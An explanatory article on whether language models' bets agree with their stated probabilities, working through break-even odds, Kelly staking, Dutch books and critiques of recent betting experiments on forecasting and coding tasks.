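# Agreement between verbalized probabilities and bet choices in language models

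## What it means for a bet to agree with a stated probability

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to text. People often ask these models how likely it is that a patient has a disease, that a bill will pass, or that a piece of code will run. The number a model writes in reply is its stated probability, which researchers also call a verbalized probability or verbal confidence. Another way to measure a model's confidence is to offer it a bet on the proposition and see whether it accepts. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have compared the two kinds of answer. The comparison matters partly for a practical reason. Models now act as well as advise, and someone who reads "90% sure" and then lets the model act is assuming that the model's actions will be consistent with that number.

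*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) includes a pair of prompts about a 70-year-old man who reports no hypertension, diabetes or history of cardiovascular disease. The first prompt reads "Estimate the probability that this patient has chronic kidney disease (CKD)." The second describes a bet with a net gain of 2 points if the man has the disease, a net loss of 1 point if he does not, and no gain or loss if the bet is declined, followed by the question "would you recommend accepting this bet?" The model writes out its reasoning before answering each prompt.

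Suppose that a model answers 60% to the first question and declines the bet in the second. These answers seem to conflict, and the arithmetic below shows why. The comparison is only interesting if the two questions are asked in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the model can compare its earlier 60% with the payoffs and pick the matching option, which mostly tests whether it can do the arithmetic.

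### The break-even probability

Let a bet gain *g* if the proposition is true and lose *l* if it is false. A bettor who gives the proposition probability *p* has an expected gain of

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* = (*g* + *l*) × (*p* − *l*/(*g* + *l*)).

The right-hand side rearranges the left to show that the expected gain is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*), the break-even probability of the bet. A risk-neutral bettor, who cares about expected gain and not about how widely the outcomes vary, accepts the bet when *p* is above the break-even probability and declines when it is below. Scaling both payoffs by the same factor leaves the break-even probability unchanged, so such a bettor makes the same choice whether the payoffs are in points, cents or thousands of dollars.

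The same condition can be written in terms of odds. At *b*-to-1 odds, a one-dollar stake wins *b* dollars. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) write the test for a favourable bet as *bp* − (1 − *p*) > 0, so the bet breaks even when *p* = 1/(1 + *b*). The kidney bet has 2-to-1 odds, so it breaks even at one third.

A bet choice agrees with a stated probability when a risk-neutral bettor who held that probability would make the same choice. A single bet is a crude test of this, because a wide range of probabilities leads to the same yes or no. Several bets on the same proposition, at different payoffs, narrow that range. Here is a short series of such bets for a model that has stated 60%.

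| Gain if true | Loss if false | Break-even probability | Expected gain at 60% | Choice that agrees with 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33.3% | +0.8 | Accept |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | +0.2 | Accept |
| 1 | 2 | 66.7% | −0.2 | Decline |

Suppose a model states a probability of 60%. If it accepts the bets that break even at 33.3% and 50% but declines the one that breaks even at 66.7%, it has behaved as if its probability were between 50% and 66.7%. That interval is its bet-implied probability, and the model's choices agree with its stated probability because the interval contains 60%. If the model declines even the 2-to-1 bet, it has behaved as if its probability were at most 33.3%, which is too far from 60% for rounding to explain. If it accepts the bet that gains 1 and loses 2, it has behaved as if its probability were at least 66.7%, which is higher than the probability it stated.

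The width of the interval depends on how far apart the break-even probabilities of neighboring bets are. On this ladder, stated probabilities of 51% and 66% call for identical choices, so the test could miss a fair amount of disagreement. Adding a bet that gains 5 or loses 6 (break-even 54.5%) and another that gains 3 or loses 5 (break-even 62.5%) would narrow the interval to eight percentage points for a model that accepts the first and declines the second.

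Not all disagreements matter equally. By the formula above, the cost of a wrong choice is the total amount in play times the distance between *p* and the break-even point. Declining the 2-to-1 bet at 60% gives up 0.8 points in expectation. Declining a bet that breaks even at 59%, with the same 3 points in play, gives up 0.03, and a stated 60% may itself be a rounded 58%. A count of mismatches treats the two refusals alike, so it helps to know how far the mismatches lie from the break-even point. (It also helps to ask more than once, since a model's answers vary between samples.)

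Some sets of choices fit no probability. For example, a model might accept a bet that breaks even at 66.7% but decline one on the same proposition that breaks even at 33.3%. Refusing bets on both sides of a proposition can also be inconsistent. Suppose a model is offered 2-to-1 odds that the man has kidney disease and, separately, 2-to-1 odds that he does not. Refusing the first bet implies a probability of disease of at most one third, while refusing the second implies at least two thirds. Taking both bets would guarantee a profit of 1 point, because one would win 2 points and the other would lose 1. A model that refuses both is probably reluctant to bet, and we learn little from its choices about how likely it takes the disease to be. An experiment that only offers bets in favour of a proposition cannot distinguish this reluctance from a low probability.

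### Betting at a market price

Prediction markets offer the same bet in another form. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and it trades at a price *q* between zero and one dollar. The buyer can gain 1 − *q* or lose *q*, so the break-even probability is *q*. Ignoring fees, a No share costs 1 − *q* and pays $1 if the event does not happen. A risk-neutral trader therefore buys Yes when *p* is above *q* and No when *p* is below it. A model that has stated 60% should buy Yes when it costs 40 cents and No when Yes costs 70 cents. Directional consistency means betting on the side of the price that the stated probability favours, whatever the size of the stake.

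Choosing how much to stake is harder. A risk-neutral bettor, who cares only about expected gain, should stake their entire wealth on any favourable bet, but Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that over many such gambles the probability of bankruptcy approaches 1. The usual alternative is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. Under this rule, the bettor stakes the share of capital that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth.

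The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose a trader spends a fraction *f* of their capital on Yes shares at price *q*. If the event happens, capital is multiplied by 1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*; if it does not, by 1 − *f*. The expected change in log wealth is

*p* ln(1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero and solving gives a Kelly stake of

(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) on Yes, when *p* > *q*.

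The stake on No follows by replacing both numbers with their complements:

(*q* − *p*)/*q* on No, when *p* < *q*.

Under the Kelly rule, a trader who states a probability of 60% should put a third of their capital on Yes at a price of 40 cents, 20% at 50 cents, and about 2.4% at 59 cents. If Yes is priced at 70 cents, the trader should put a seventh of their capital on No. In the limit of many bets, a Kelly bettor ends up richer, with probability 1, than an otherwise identical bettor who follows another rule.

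An observer can use the Kelly formula to infer a probability from a stake. A Kelly bettor who puts 10% of their capital on Yes at 40 cents has a probability of 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 46%. If a model makes this bet after stating 60%, the direction is right but the stake is too small. Many practitioners, however, bet only a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake, either to reduce risk or because they do not fully trust their own estimate. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that betting a fraction *λ* of the Kelly stake is the same as betting the full Kelly stake on a revised probability of *λp* + (1 − *λ*)*q*, a weighted average of the bettor's own probability *p* and the market's *q*. In the example *λ* is 0.3, and 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% is again 46%. An observer therefore cannot tell from the stake alone whether the bettor believes 46%, believes 60% and is cautious, or started at 60% and moved most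 of the way to the market price.

When an experiment asks for a probability without showing the price and then shows the price with the bet, the two answers are harder to compare, because the price is information that may have changed the bettor's belief. In theory, a rational trader facing rational opponents should defer to the price completely and never trade, because a price that reflects everyone's knowledge is at least as informative as any one trader's belief. In practice people trade anyway, but a model that states 60%, is then shown a market price of 40%, and passes might still have revised its estimate for a good reason. Asking for the probability again with the price in view would help to settle whether it did.

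### Why bets came to measure belief, and where they fail

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey set out the idea that bets reveal belief in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He argued that the degree of a belief, such as two thirds, is how far a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the suggestion that it is the strength of a feeling, since people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. People traditionally measured degree of belief by proposing a bet and finding the lowest odds the person would take, and Ramsey considered this method "fundamentally sound".

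Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, reached a similar conclusion in 1937 by a different method. In his setup, a person names a price for a ticket that pays 1 if an event occurs, knowing that an opponent may then choose to buy or sell at that price. The price is the person's probability for the event. The person can't act on a general dislike of betting, because they have to trade whichever way the opponent chooses. Experimenters nearly always let language models decline a bet, so their experiments lack this safeguard.

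Ramsey also explained why bets measure belief inexactly. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. People may like or dislike gambling, whatever the odds. The offer of a bet may also change the opinion it is meant to measure, as displaying a market price may. To address these problems, Ramsey replaced money with a scale of value built from the person's own preferences, so that belief and desire could be worked out together.

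The point about money deserves numbers, because it shows that a refusal can be perfectly rational. Take a bettor who has $100 and who maximizes expected log wealth, as a Kelly bettor does. Someone offers this bettor a $50 bet at even odds, take it or leave it. Accepting leads to $150 or $50, and declining leaves $100. Accepting is better only if

*p* ln 150 + (1 − *p*) ln 50 > ln 100,

which simplifies to *p* > ln 2 / ln 3, or about 63%. The risk-neutral break-even point for the same bet is 50%. A bettor who sincerely believes 60% should therefore decline, and an observer who assumed risk neutrality would conclude, wrongly, that the bettor's real probability was below 50%.

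The problem here is the size of the stake. At even odds and the same 60%, the same bettor would bet $20, which is the Kelly stake, and would accept anything up to about $39. For a $1 bet, the required probability falls to 50.25%. A risk-averse bettor needs a favourable expected gain before accepting a gamble, but when the stake is small relative to wealth, this bettor follows nearly the same rule as a risk-neutral one. At 2-to-1 odds and a sincere 60%, the log-utility bettor with $100 declines only when the stake reaches about $75, so risk aversion of this kind can't explain turning down a $1 bet on those terms.

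It is unclear how this applies to a language model. A model offered points has no bank balance to compare them with unless the prompt supplies one. The kidney prompt asks whether the model would *recommend* the bet, so the model might be cautious on behalf of an imagined user. Training may also have made a model reluctant to endorse gambling, which diminishing returns would not explain. Smolin and Wilder discuss almost the same case as the model that says 60% and refuses 2-to-1 odds, and ask whether it shows a failure to hold coherent beliefs. They leave open whether a shift in behaviour under a betting frame is irrational, since risk aversion could account for it. They also suggest that the stated probability and the choice may both draw on one underlying estimate but convert it to different scales. Disagreement at the risk-neutral threshold is therefore not enough to show that a model's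 beliefs are incoherent or that its answers are insincere.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran a version of this test on people in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). They asked general-knowledge questions and had subjects state the odds that each answer was right. Some subjects could then gamble on the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. The subject would pay a dollar for each of these answers that was wrong. The experimenter would draw a chip for each of these answers from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, and pay the subject a dollar for every red chip. A red chip comes up once in 51 draws on average, which is how often a 50-to-1 answer should be wrong, so subjects who meant their stated odds could expect at least to break even. Subjects were willing to gamble on these terms, but their near-certain answers were wrong far more often than once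 in 51.

### Agreement is not calibration

Those subjects' bets agreed with their stated probabilities, but the probabilities were badly off. Agreement is different from calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the propositions to which it gives 60% turn out to be true. An experimenter needs outcomes to check calibration, but can check agreement from the stated probability, the payoffs and the choice, without finding out whether the man in the profile has kidney disease.

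Agreement and calibration can each occur without the other. Suppose a model states 90% for a large group of propositions, only half of which are true, and accepts every bet that breaks even below 90%. Its bets agree perfectly with its stated probabilities, but it will lose an average of 1.5 points on each bet that would gain 1 or lose 4, which breaks even at 80%. A well-calibrated model might instead state 60% but turn down the 2-to-1 bet, so that its choice disagrees with its stated probability. The calibrated model is far better for someone who wants forecasts, but the overconfident model is better for someone who wants to predict a model's actions from its words.

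### Agreement is not coherence among probabilities

Some research also uses bets to analyze a model's stated probabilities without offering the model any bets. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced all of them, if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it. A Dutch book is a combination of bets at those probabilities that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to measure incoherence. They asked models for the probabilities of various events in the next day's return on a stock, one event per session with no shared memory, and then computed the largest profit per unit staked that an opponent could guarantee by trading against the answers.

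In one example, the model stated probabilities for three ranges of a stock's next return, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns: 40.00% for between −1 and 0, 38.33% for between 0 and 1, and 81.67% for between −1 and 1. The third range combines the first two, so its probability must be their sum, but they add up to only 78.33%. An opponent can buy a third of a unit of a bet on each narrow range and sell a third of a unit of a bet on the wide one. The payouts always cancel, since the return falls in the wide range exactly when it falls in one of the narrow ones, and the opponent keeps the difference in price, about 0.011 per unit staked. Moving each probability by the same 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points, makes the set coherent if the two narrow ones go up and the wide one goes down. Any correction must move at least one of them by that much.

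Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less. Irrelevant remarks from the person asking, such as having drunk coffee that morning, tended to increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, but it almost vanished when one query included all 14 one-day events. This is another reason to ask related questions in separate contexts, because a model given them together may make its answers more consistent than they would be for a user who asks only one.

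None of this measures agreement, because the profit is computed from the stated probabilities and nobody asked the models whether they would take the bets. Andrews and Sarkar call coherence a property of the responses, which may or may not reflect what a model "truly" believes. A model that states 60% for an event and 40% for its opposite is coherent on that pair, but it can still refuse a 2-to-1 bet on the event. A model could also state the three faulty probabilities above and bet according to each of them. Its bets would all agree with its stated probabilities, and it would be certain to lose money. A model that declined all bets couldn't lose money to the opponent, even if its probabilities were incoherent.

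Coherence does not guarantee accuracy either. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. In the stock data, more coherent models tended to forecast more accurately (rank correlation 0.91), but that is an empirical finding about these models on this task.

### Text-completion probabilities are not bets

The phrase "revealed belief" has caused some confusion because economists use it for beliefs inferred from choices, while some machine-learning researchers have used it for the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2026) read those probabilities directly in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. They called them revealed beliefs in a 2024 version of the paper, but in the published version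 they write of implicit reasoning, which they contrast with the explicit answers a model gives to multiple-choice questions.

Mondal and colleagues' simplest example uses two fair dice. The explicit question asks for the probability that the faces sum to 7 and offers several answers. The implicit version is an unfinished sentence, "The sum of their faces is equal to", and the researchers measure how much probability the model gives each continuation from 2 to 12. Ideally, these probabilities would match the true ones, with 7 at one in six, or at least be highest for 7. They found that models did well on the explicit questions, but that their completion probabilities were often far from the true values.

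The gap can matter in medical questions. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards, and told it that 18% of staff work in surgical wards. When asked in multiple-choice form how likely a worker named Sam was to suffer from anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. In open conversation, it first named anxiety as Sam's likely condition, saying that anxiety had the highest rate, 13%, inside surgical wards. It then calculated the weighted averages and got 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, which contradicted its diagnosis.

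That is a mismatch between two outputs of one model, and it resembles the mismatch between a stated probability and a bet. But a completion has no payoffs, so it has no break-even point. The comparison is also with the true odds, whereas a test of agreement compares the model's bets with its own stated probability. And a lopsided completion may be reasonable. A model that treats the unfinished sentence about the dice as a request for the single best guess might put 90% of its next-token probability on "7". The same model could state one in six when asked, accept a bet on 7 that gains 6 against a loss of 1 (break-even 14.3%), and decline one that gains only 4 (break-even 20%). Both choices would agree with its stated probability.

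## Bets on forecasting questions at a market price

Testing whether a model's bets agree with its stated probabilities requires payoffs, which a text completion lacks. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) supplied them by giving seven models an imaginary $100 to bet on open forecasting questions. They found that the models often bet against their own probabilities, some of them more than half the time. The models saw a market price when they bet but not when they gave their probabilities, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the result holds, a model's stated probability is a poor guide to what the model will do.

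Pal and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 17 November 2025, revised it on 4 December, and later retitled it *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. The December version begins with a test of whether models follow Bayes' rule when they learn more about a patient. The retitled version replaces this with a test of when models choose to call a search tool. Both versions contain the betting experiment and a test of how models react when a user challenges an answer.

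### The two conversations

The researchers chose 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events in politics, science, technology and other fields. Each question had at least 100 forecasters and opened after 1 January 2025, by which time the training data of all seven models had ended. Metaculus collects forecasts and does not sell shares, so the "market price" was the crowd's forecast presented as betting odds.

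Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small have public weights. The other four models are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All seven are old by the standards of late 2026.

The researchers measured each model's confidence in two ways. To get a stated probability, they let the model analyze the question and then had it write a number between 0 and 1. To get a logit confidence, they told the model to answer with a single letter, T if it thought the event would happen and F if not. They then took the probability the model gave each letter as its next token and divided T's probability by the sum of the two.

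As with the completions about dice, a logit confidence can be far from the probability the model would state. A model that would state a 30% chance of an event might put 98% of its probability on F, which gives a logit confidence of 2%. If a Yes share costs 10 cents, the stated 30% favours buying Yes, while the logit confidence of 2% favours buying No. So a bet that contradicts the logit confidence may still agree with the stated probability, which is the number a user sees.

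The bet took place in a separate conversation. One example question is whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The prompt lists a market probability of 0.454 for Yes and 0.546 for No, with matching payouts, equivalent to selling Yes shares at 45.4 cents. The instructions are to estimate the true probability, compare it with the market's, and state how much of the $100 to bet and on which side. The model may reason first, but it has to make a bet.

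Each model bet under two goals. With linear utility, the model should act as a risk-neutral bettor and stake all $100 on the side its probability favours. With logarithmic utility, it should bet the Kelly stake. The prompt for logarithmic utility names the Kelly criterion and includes an example of a correct bet.

### How far a bet is from the best one

Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for the revenue question but bets $20 on Yes at a price of 45.4 cents. At that price, a 30% probability implies a bet on No, with a Kelly stake of 0.154/0.454 of the model's capital, or about $34.

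Pal and colleagues would score this bet in two ways. The first is its distance from the optimal bet, measured in dollars on a line from $100 on No to $100 on Yes. Here the distance is about $54 out of a possible $200. The second is directional consistency, which this bet fails because it is on Yes rather than No.

The table shows both measures for several bets by a model that has stated 30%.

| Bet at a price of 45.4 cents | On the side that 30% favours? | Distance from the log-utility optimum ($33.9 on No) | Distance from the linear-utility optimum ($100 on No) |
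|---|---|---|---|
| $33.9 on No | Yes | 0 | 66.1 |
| $80 on No | Yes | 46.1 | 20 |
| No bet | Neither side | 33.9 | 100 |
| $20 on Yes | No | 53.9 | 120 |

For comparison, the researchers also calculated the average distance for two simple strategies, never betting and always betting as if the probability were 50%. In this example, the second strategy puts $8.4 on Yes under log utility, which is 42.3 away from the optimum.

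Under log utility, a bettor who chooses the right side but bets too much can do worse than one who never bets. The $80 bet on No has this problem because it is more than twice the Kelly stake. A large average distance could therefore come from betting on the wrong side, betting too much on the right side, or both. Directional consistency does not depend on bet size, which makes it the more informative of the two measures.

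### What the models did

Before the forecasting questions, the researchers checked whether the models could bet sensibly when the probability was obvious. They offered bets on a fair coin, with heads priced at 25 cents. A model should bet all $100 on heads under linear utility, and a third of it under log utility. Most of the models passed this check.

The models did much worse on the Metaculus questions. For every combination of model, utility and confidence measure, at most 79% of bets fell on the side that the model's confidence favoured. A rate of 79% still leaves about 77 of the 366 bets on the other side, and its standard error is only about two percentage points. The GPT models were inconsistent in most cases, which is worse than the half expected from choosing sides at random.

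Under log utility, most models' bets were also further from their own optimum, on average, than those of either imaginary bettor, for both stated probabilities and logit confidences. Judged by their own probabilities, the models would have done better to keep their bets closer to zero.

Pal and colleagues also compared each model's bets under the two utilities. The utility should affect how much a model bets but not which side it takes, and the models did mostly take the same side under both, with a correlation of around 85–90%. Pal and colleagues concluded that the models act consistently but that their actions do not follow from the beliefs they report.

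### What the coin toss could not detect

The coin-toss check is meant to rule out the explanation that the models simply don't know how to bet, but it only partly does so.

One problem is an error in the log-utility version of the prompt, which gives two examples at a price of 25 cents. In the first, the true probability is 35% and the prompt correctly gives the Kelly bet as $13.3 on Yes. In the second, the true probability is 15% and the prompt gives the Kelly bet as $13.3 on No. The correct bet is $40, because the formula for a No bet divides the ten-point difference by the price of Yes, 0.25. The $13.3 figure seems to come from dividing by 0.75, as in the first example.

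This probably did little harm to the coin toss itself, where the right bet is on Yes. The Metaculus prompt contains a single, correct example, a bet of $18.3 on Yes at a probability of 55.4% and a price of 45.4 cents, so the model has to work out the size of a No bet without help. A model that made the same mistake as the coin-toss prompt would be only about $6 off in the revenue example, but the error grows when the price of Yes is low. For a stated 2% at a price of 10 cents, the Kelly stake is $80 on No, and the mistaken formula gives about $9. Errors like this could account for some of the large distances under log utility, but not for bets on the wrong side.

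A model may bet against its own stated probability because it ignores the price and backs whichever outcome seems more likely. Suppose it states 30% and Yes shares cost 20 cents. It should buy Yes, because the price is below its stated probability, but a model with this habit would buy No. A fair coin toss can't be used to test for the habit, since neither side is more likely. A die would work better. If a bet on rolling a 5 or 6 costs 20 cents, the correct choice is to buy Yes even though No is twice as likely.

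A model that backs the likelier outcome is, in a sense, acting on its stated probability, but it doesn't account for the odds. This is a different fault from stating one probability in conversation and betting according to another. The directional measure counts both faults, which affects how we read the main result.

### A displayed price can change the belief

The models saw only the question when they gave their probabilities, but when they bet, they also saw the forecast of at least 100 people. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models playing a game with hidden information, notes a related difference, which is that Pal and colleagues elicit confidence in a static setting and observe behaviour in an interactive one. Using separate conversations is a good way to stop a model from copying its earlier answer, but here the model also had different evidence in each conversation.

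Seeing a market price probably affects what models believe. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions from prediction markets, and some models receive the market's forecast in the prompt. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it was given. The model matched the market's forecast exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation was half a percentage point.

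Dominus (2026) warns in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the same benchmark, that a correlation does not reveal how a model arrived at its answer. But the institute also runs its own baseline models twice on each question, once with the price and once without, so any systematic difference comes from the price. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs on an accuracy scale where always answering 50% would score 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so these models moved a long way towards the market price without simply copying it.

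In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models both market prices and news reports. Most of the models produced probabilities close to the market's, but less extreme when the market's were near 0 or 1.

Models do not always defer to the market price, however. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents bet on football matches at a bookmaker's prices. Claude mentioned the market in every forecast but bet against it 58% of the time. Pal and colleagues' prompt might encourage such independence, since it includes the warning that "the market is inefficient and may not reflect the true odds". But in their December text, they describe the prompt as stressing that the market is fair and free of arbitrage. That may mean only that the odds contain no fee, but a model that took "fair" to mean accurate would have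 reason to trust the price.

The market price can easily explain bets that are too small for the model's stated probability, since a model that moves its estimate halfway towards the price should also halve its Kelly stake.

A bet on the wrong side is harder to explain, because moving a belief part of the way towards the price never changes which side it favours. A model that starts at 30% when the price is 45.4% should still bet on No if its belief rises but stays below 45.4%. The price could explain a bet on Yes only if the model's belief moved past it.

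This could happen if the model copies the price almost exactly. Its estimate would then differ from the price by a tiny amount in either direction, and it would still have to bet on one side. This would push the rate of directional consistency down towards 50%. The price might also lead the model to reconsider the question. A model that first said 30% could take the higher price as a sign that it had missed something, think again about how fast AI companies are growing, and raise its estimate to 50%. A bet on Yes would then be consistent with its new estimate.

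A second forecast would show whether this happens. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 for a forecast, showed each model the median forecast of a human crowd, and asked it to update if necessary. The study did this three times per question. Pal and colleagues' prompt tells the model to form a new estimate before betting, but they have no second forecast to compare with the bets.

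Without that comparison, the experiment supports a narrower claim than the one Pal and colleagues make. It shows that a probability these models gave without seeing the price was a poor guide to which side they would take after seeing it, but not that they were betting against what they believed at the time. This unreliability is still a problem for a user who asks a model for a forecast and later has it trade on a market, where it will see prices.

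### Small disagreements count as much as large ones

The directional measure counts every mismatched bet equally, whether the stated probability is one point from the price or fifty. When the gap is one point, a slightly different wording of the question might have moved the model's estimate to the other side of the price.

Pal and colleagues write that models bet even against their high-confidence predictions. However, they do not break the inconsistent bets down by the distance between the stated probability and the price, and a high-confidence prediction can be close to the price. If a model states a 97% probability of Yes when Yes costs 98 cents, its probability favours betting on No by only one point. The researchers count a bet on Yes as inconsistent, even though the model is nearly sure of Yes.

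Random variation in a model's estimates could make its bets disagree with its stated probabilities. Suppose a model's estimates vary each time someone asks, centring on 50% with a standard deviation of five points, and the model always bets on the side its latest estimate favours. At a price of 45.4 cents, any one estimate favours Yes about 82% of the time, so the estimate it states and the one it bets on will fall on different sides of the price in about 29% of cases. If its estimates centred on 60%, this would almost never happen.

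Prices near zero or a dollar leave even less room for error. Half of the market questions on ForecastBench have a price within five cents of zero or a dollar, according to Dominus. If the Metaculus questions are at all similar, rounding alone could reverse some of the recommended bets. For example, if a model estimates a 3% probability but rounds it to 5%, its answer appears to favour Yes at a price of 4 cents, although its estimate favours No.

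Under linear utility, a small change in stated probability can reverse the optimal bet. At a price of 45.4 cents, the optimal bet is $100 on No if the model states 45% and $100 on Yes if it states 46%, so a change of one point moves the optimal bet by 200, the maximum distance. A cautious model also scores badly even when it chooses the right side, because a $20 bet is 80 away from the optimum.

The Kelly stake changes gradually, so it is a fairer benchmark, but it assumes that the bettor fully trusts their own estimate. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) points out that Kelly betting treats the gap between a forecaster's estimate and the market price as a real advantage, and can produce far too large a bet when the estimate is poor. A bet smaller than the Kelly stake could therefore reflect caution, or a failure to follow the prompt's instruction to use the Kelly criterion,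 so it isn't good evidence that the model has abandoned its stated probability.

For these reasons, the distances are weak evidence of a gap between stated probabilities and bets. The directional results are stronger evidence. They would be stronger still if we knew how many of the inconsistent bets were on questions where the model and the market clearly disagreed.

### Stable bets rule out some explanations

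Random variation can't be the whole explanation, because the models mostly took the same side under both utilities. If the reported 85–90% is the share of questions on which the two bets matched, the models changed sides on 10–15% of questions. If it is a correlation coefficient, and each model divided its bets evenly between Yes and No, they changed sides on only 5–7.5%. The hypothetical model in the last example would change sides much more often on questions close to the price.

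If a model's stated probabilities and bets came from the same underlying belief and varied by the same amount, they would point to different sides on about 10–15% of questions. They actually did so on at least 21%, and on more than half for the GPT models. Stated probabilities might vary more than bets, but random variation around a shared belief shouldn't produce disagreement in a clear majority of cases, so something systematic must separate the two answers.

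Pal and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the methods for eliciting confidence are poor, so the number they extract is not the model's real confidence. The other is that the model has no fixed confidence, and what it appears to believe depends on how someone asks. Either could produce stable bets. Under the second, for instance, a model might reliably reach one estimate when asked for a probability and another when asked to bet.

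But we would also expect stable bets if the price changed the model's belief, since the model saw the same price under both utilities. We would expect them too if the model habitually backed the likelier outcome. The stability is good evidence against noise in the bets, but it does little to distinguish between these other explanations.

Models may also prefer one side, which could explain why some did worse than chance. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model's confidence is below the price on 70% of questions, so it should usually bet on No, but it bets on Yes 80% of the time regardless of the question. Its bets will match its confidence on only 38% of questions: 24% where both favour Yes and 14% where both favour No. The Metaculus prompt could encourage a preference for Yes, because its only example is a bet on Yes by someone whose estimate is ten points above the market. Reversing the example,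 so that the estimate is ten points below the market and the bet is on No, would test whether it influenced the results.

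## Coding contracts that pay or cost one dollar

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models bet, in effect, on whether they would solve programming tasks. The models saw the payoffs both when they stated a probability and when they chose, whereas Pal and colleagues' models bet on events in the outside world and saw the prices only when they bet. The models' choices on the programming tasks closely followed their stated probabilities, although those probabilities were far too high.

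### Nine contracts in a row

The prompt casts the model as a software contractor. Each contract is for a Python function described in BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with automated tests. The model earns $1 if its code passes every test and pays $1 if it fails any of them. Declining costs nothing. Because the gain and loss are equal, accepting a contract breaks even on average when the probability of passing every test is 50%.

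For each contract, the model states how likely it is to solve the task in a single attempt, then says whether it accepts. If it accepts, it writes the code and learns whether the code passed. It then sees its total profit and the next of the nine contracts. The main purpose was to test whether models become less overconfident after failing.

Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model would succeed half the time. They found 271 tasks that every model in their original set solved and 193 that every one failed. They then listed all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine contracts and filled each with randomly drawn tasks of the right kind, which gave each model 4,608 decisions. When GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, the researchers replaced the tasks on which the new models' results differed from those of the original set. A model that accepted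 every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average $4.50 per sequence.

The other models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. None of them could use hidden reasoning in this experiment, because a reasoning model might have solved the task before estimating its chance of success.

### A fitted threshold instead of the break-even point

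In an appendix, Barkan and colleagues compared each model's decisions with its stated probabilities. They looked for any probability threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. They did not test for a threshold of 50% specifically, because they reasoned that a rational agent who dislikes risk may need better than even odds, and how much better may depend on how much money the agent already has.

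Barkan and colleagues therefore grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far, a whole number of dollars from −8 to 8. In each group, they found the threshold that sorted the most decisions correctly and recorded the share it sorted correctly. Averaged across the groups, this share was close to 1 for every model. They concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, and took this as evidence that models reliably report their own confidence.

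This standard is looser than agreement at the offered odds. Suppose a model accepts contracts at stated probabilities of 95%, 85% and 75%, and declines at 65%, 55% and 40%. A threshold of 70% predicts all six decisions. A risk-neutral bettor with the same probabilities would also have accepted the contracts at 65% and 55%, so only four of the model's six decisions agree with its stated probabilities. The appendix does not report how many real decisions fit a threshold but disagreed with the offered odds.

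### From thresholds to utilities

The thresholds also show how much each model seemed to dislike losing. An agent whose probability is exactly at its threshold should not care whether it accepts or declines. If *u*(*w*) is the value the agent places on having *w* dollars and *p*ₜ(*w*) is its threshold at that wealth, then

*p*ₜ(*w*) *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*ₜ(*w*)) *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

The left side is the expected value of accepting and the right side is the value of declining. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so Barkan and colleagues set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. At zero wealth the equation becomes *p*ₜ(0) + (1 − *p*ₜ(0)) *u*(−1) = 0, so a threshold of 0.70 gives *u*(−1) = −0.70/0.30, or about −2.33. Losing a dollar from zero wealth therefore lowers utility about 2.33 times as much as winning one raises it. Here is the same calculation for other thresholds.

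| Threshold at zero wealth | Implied value of losing $1, if winning $1 is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1 |
| 60% | −1.5 |
| 70% | −2.33 |
| 80% | −4 |
| 90% | −9 |

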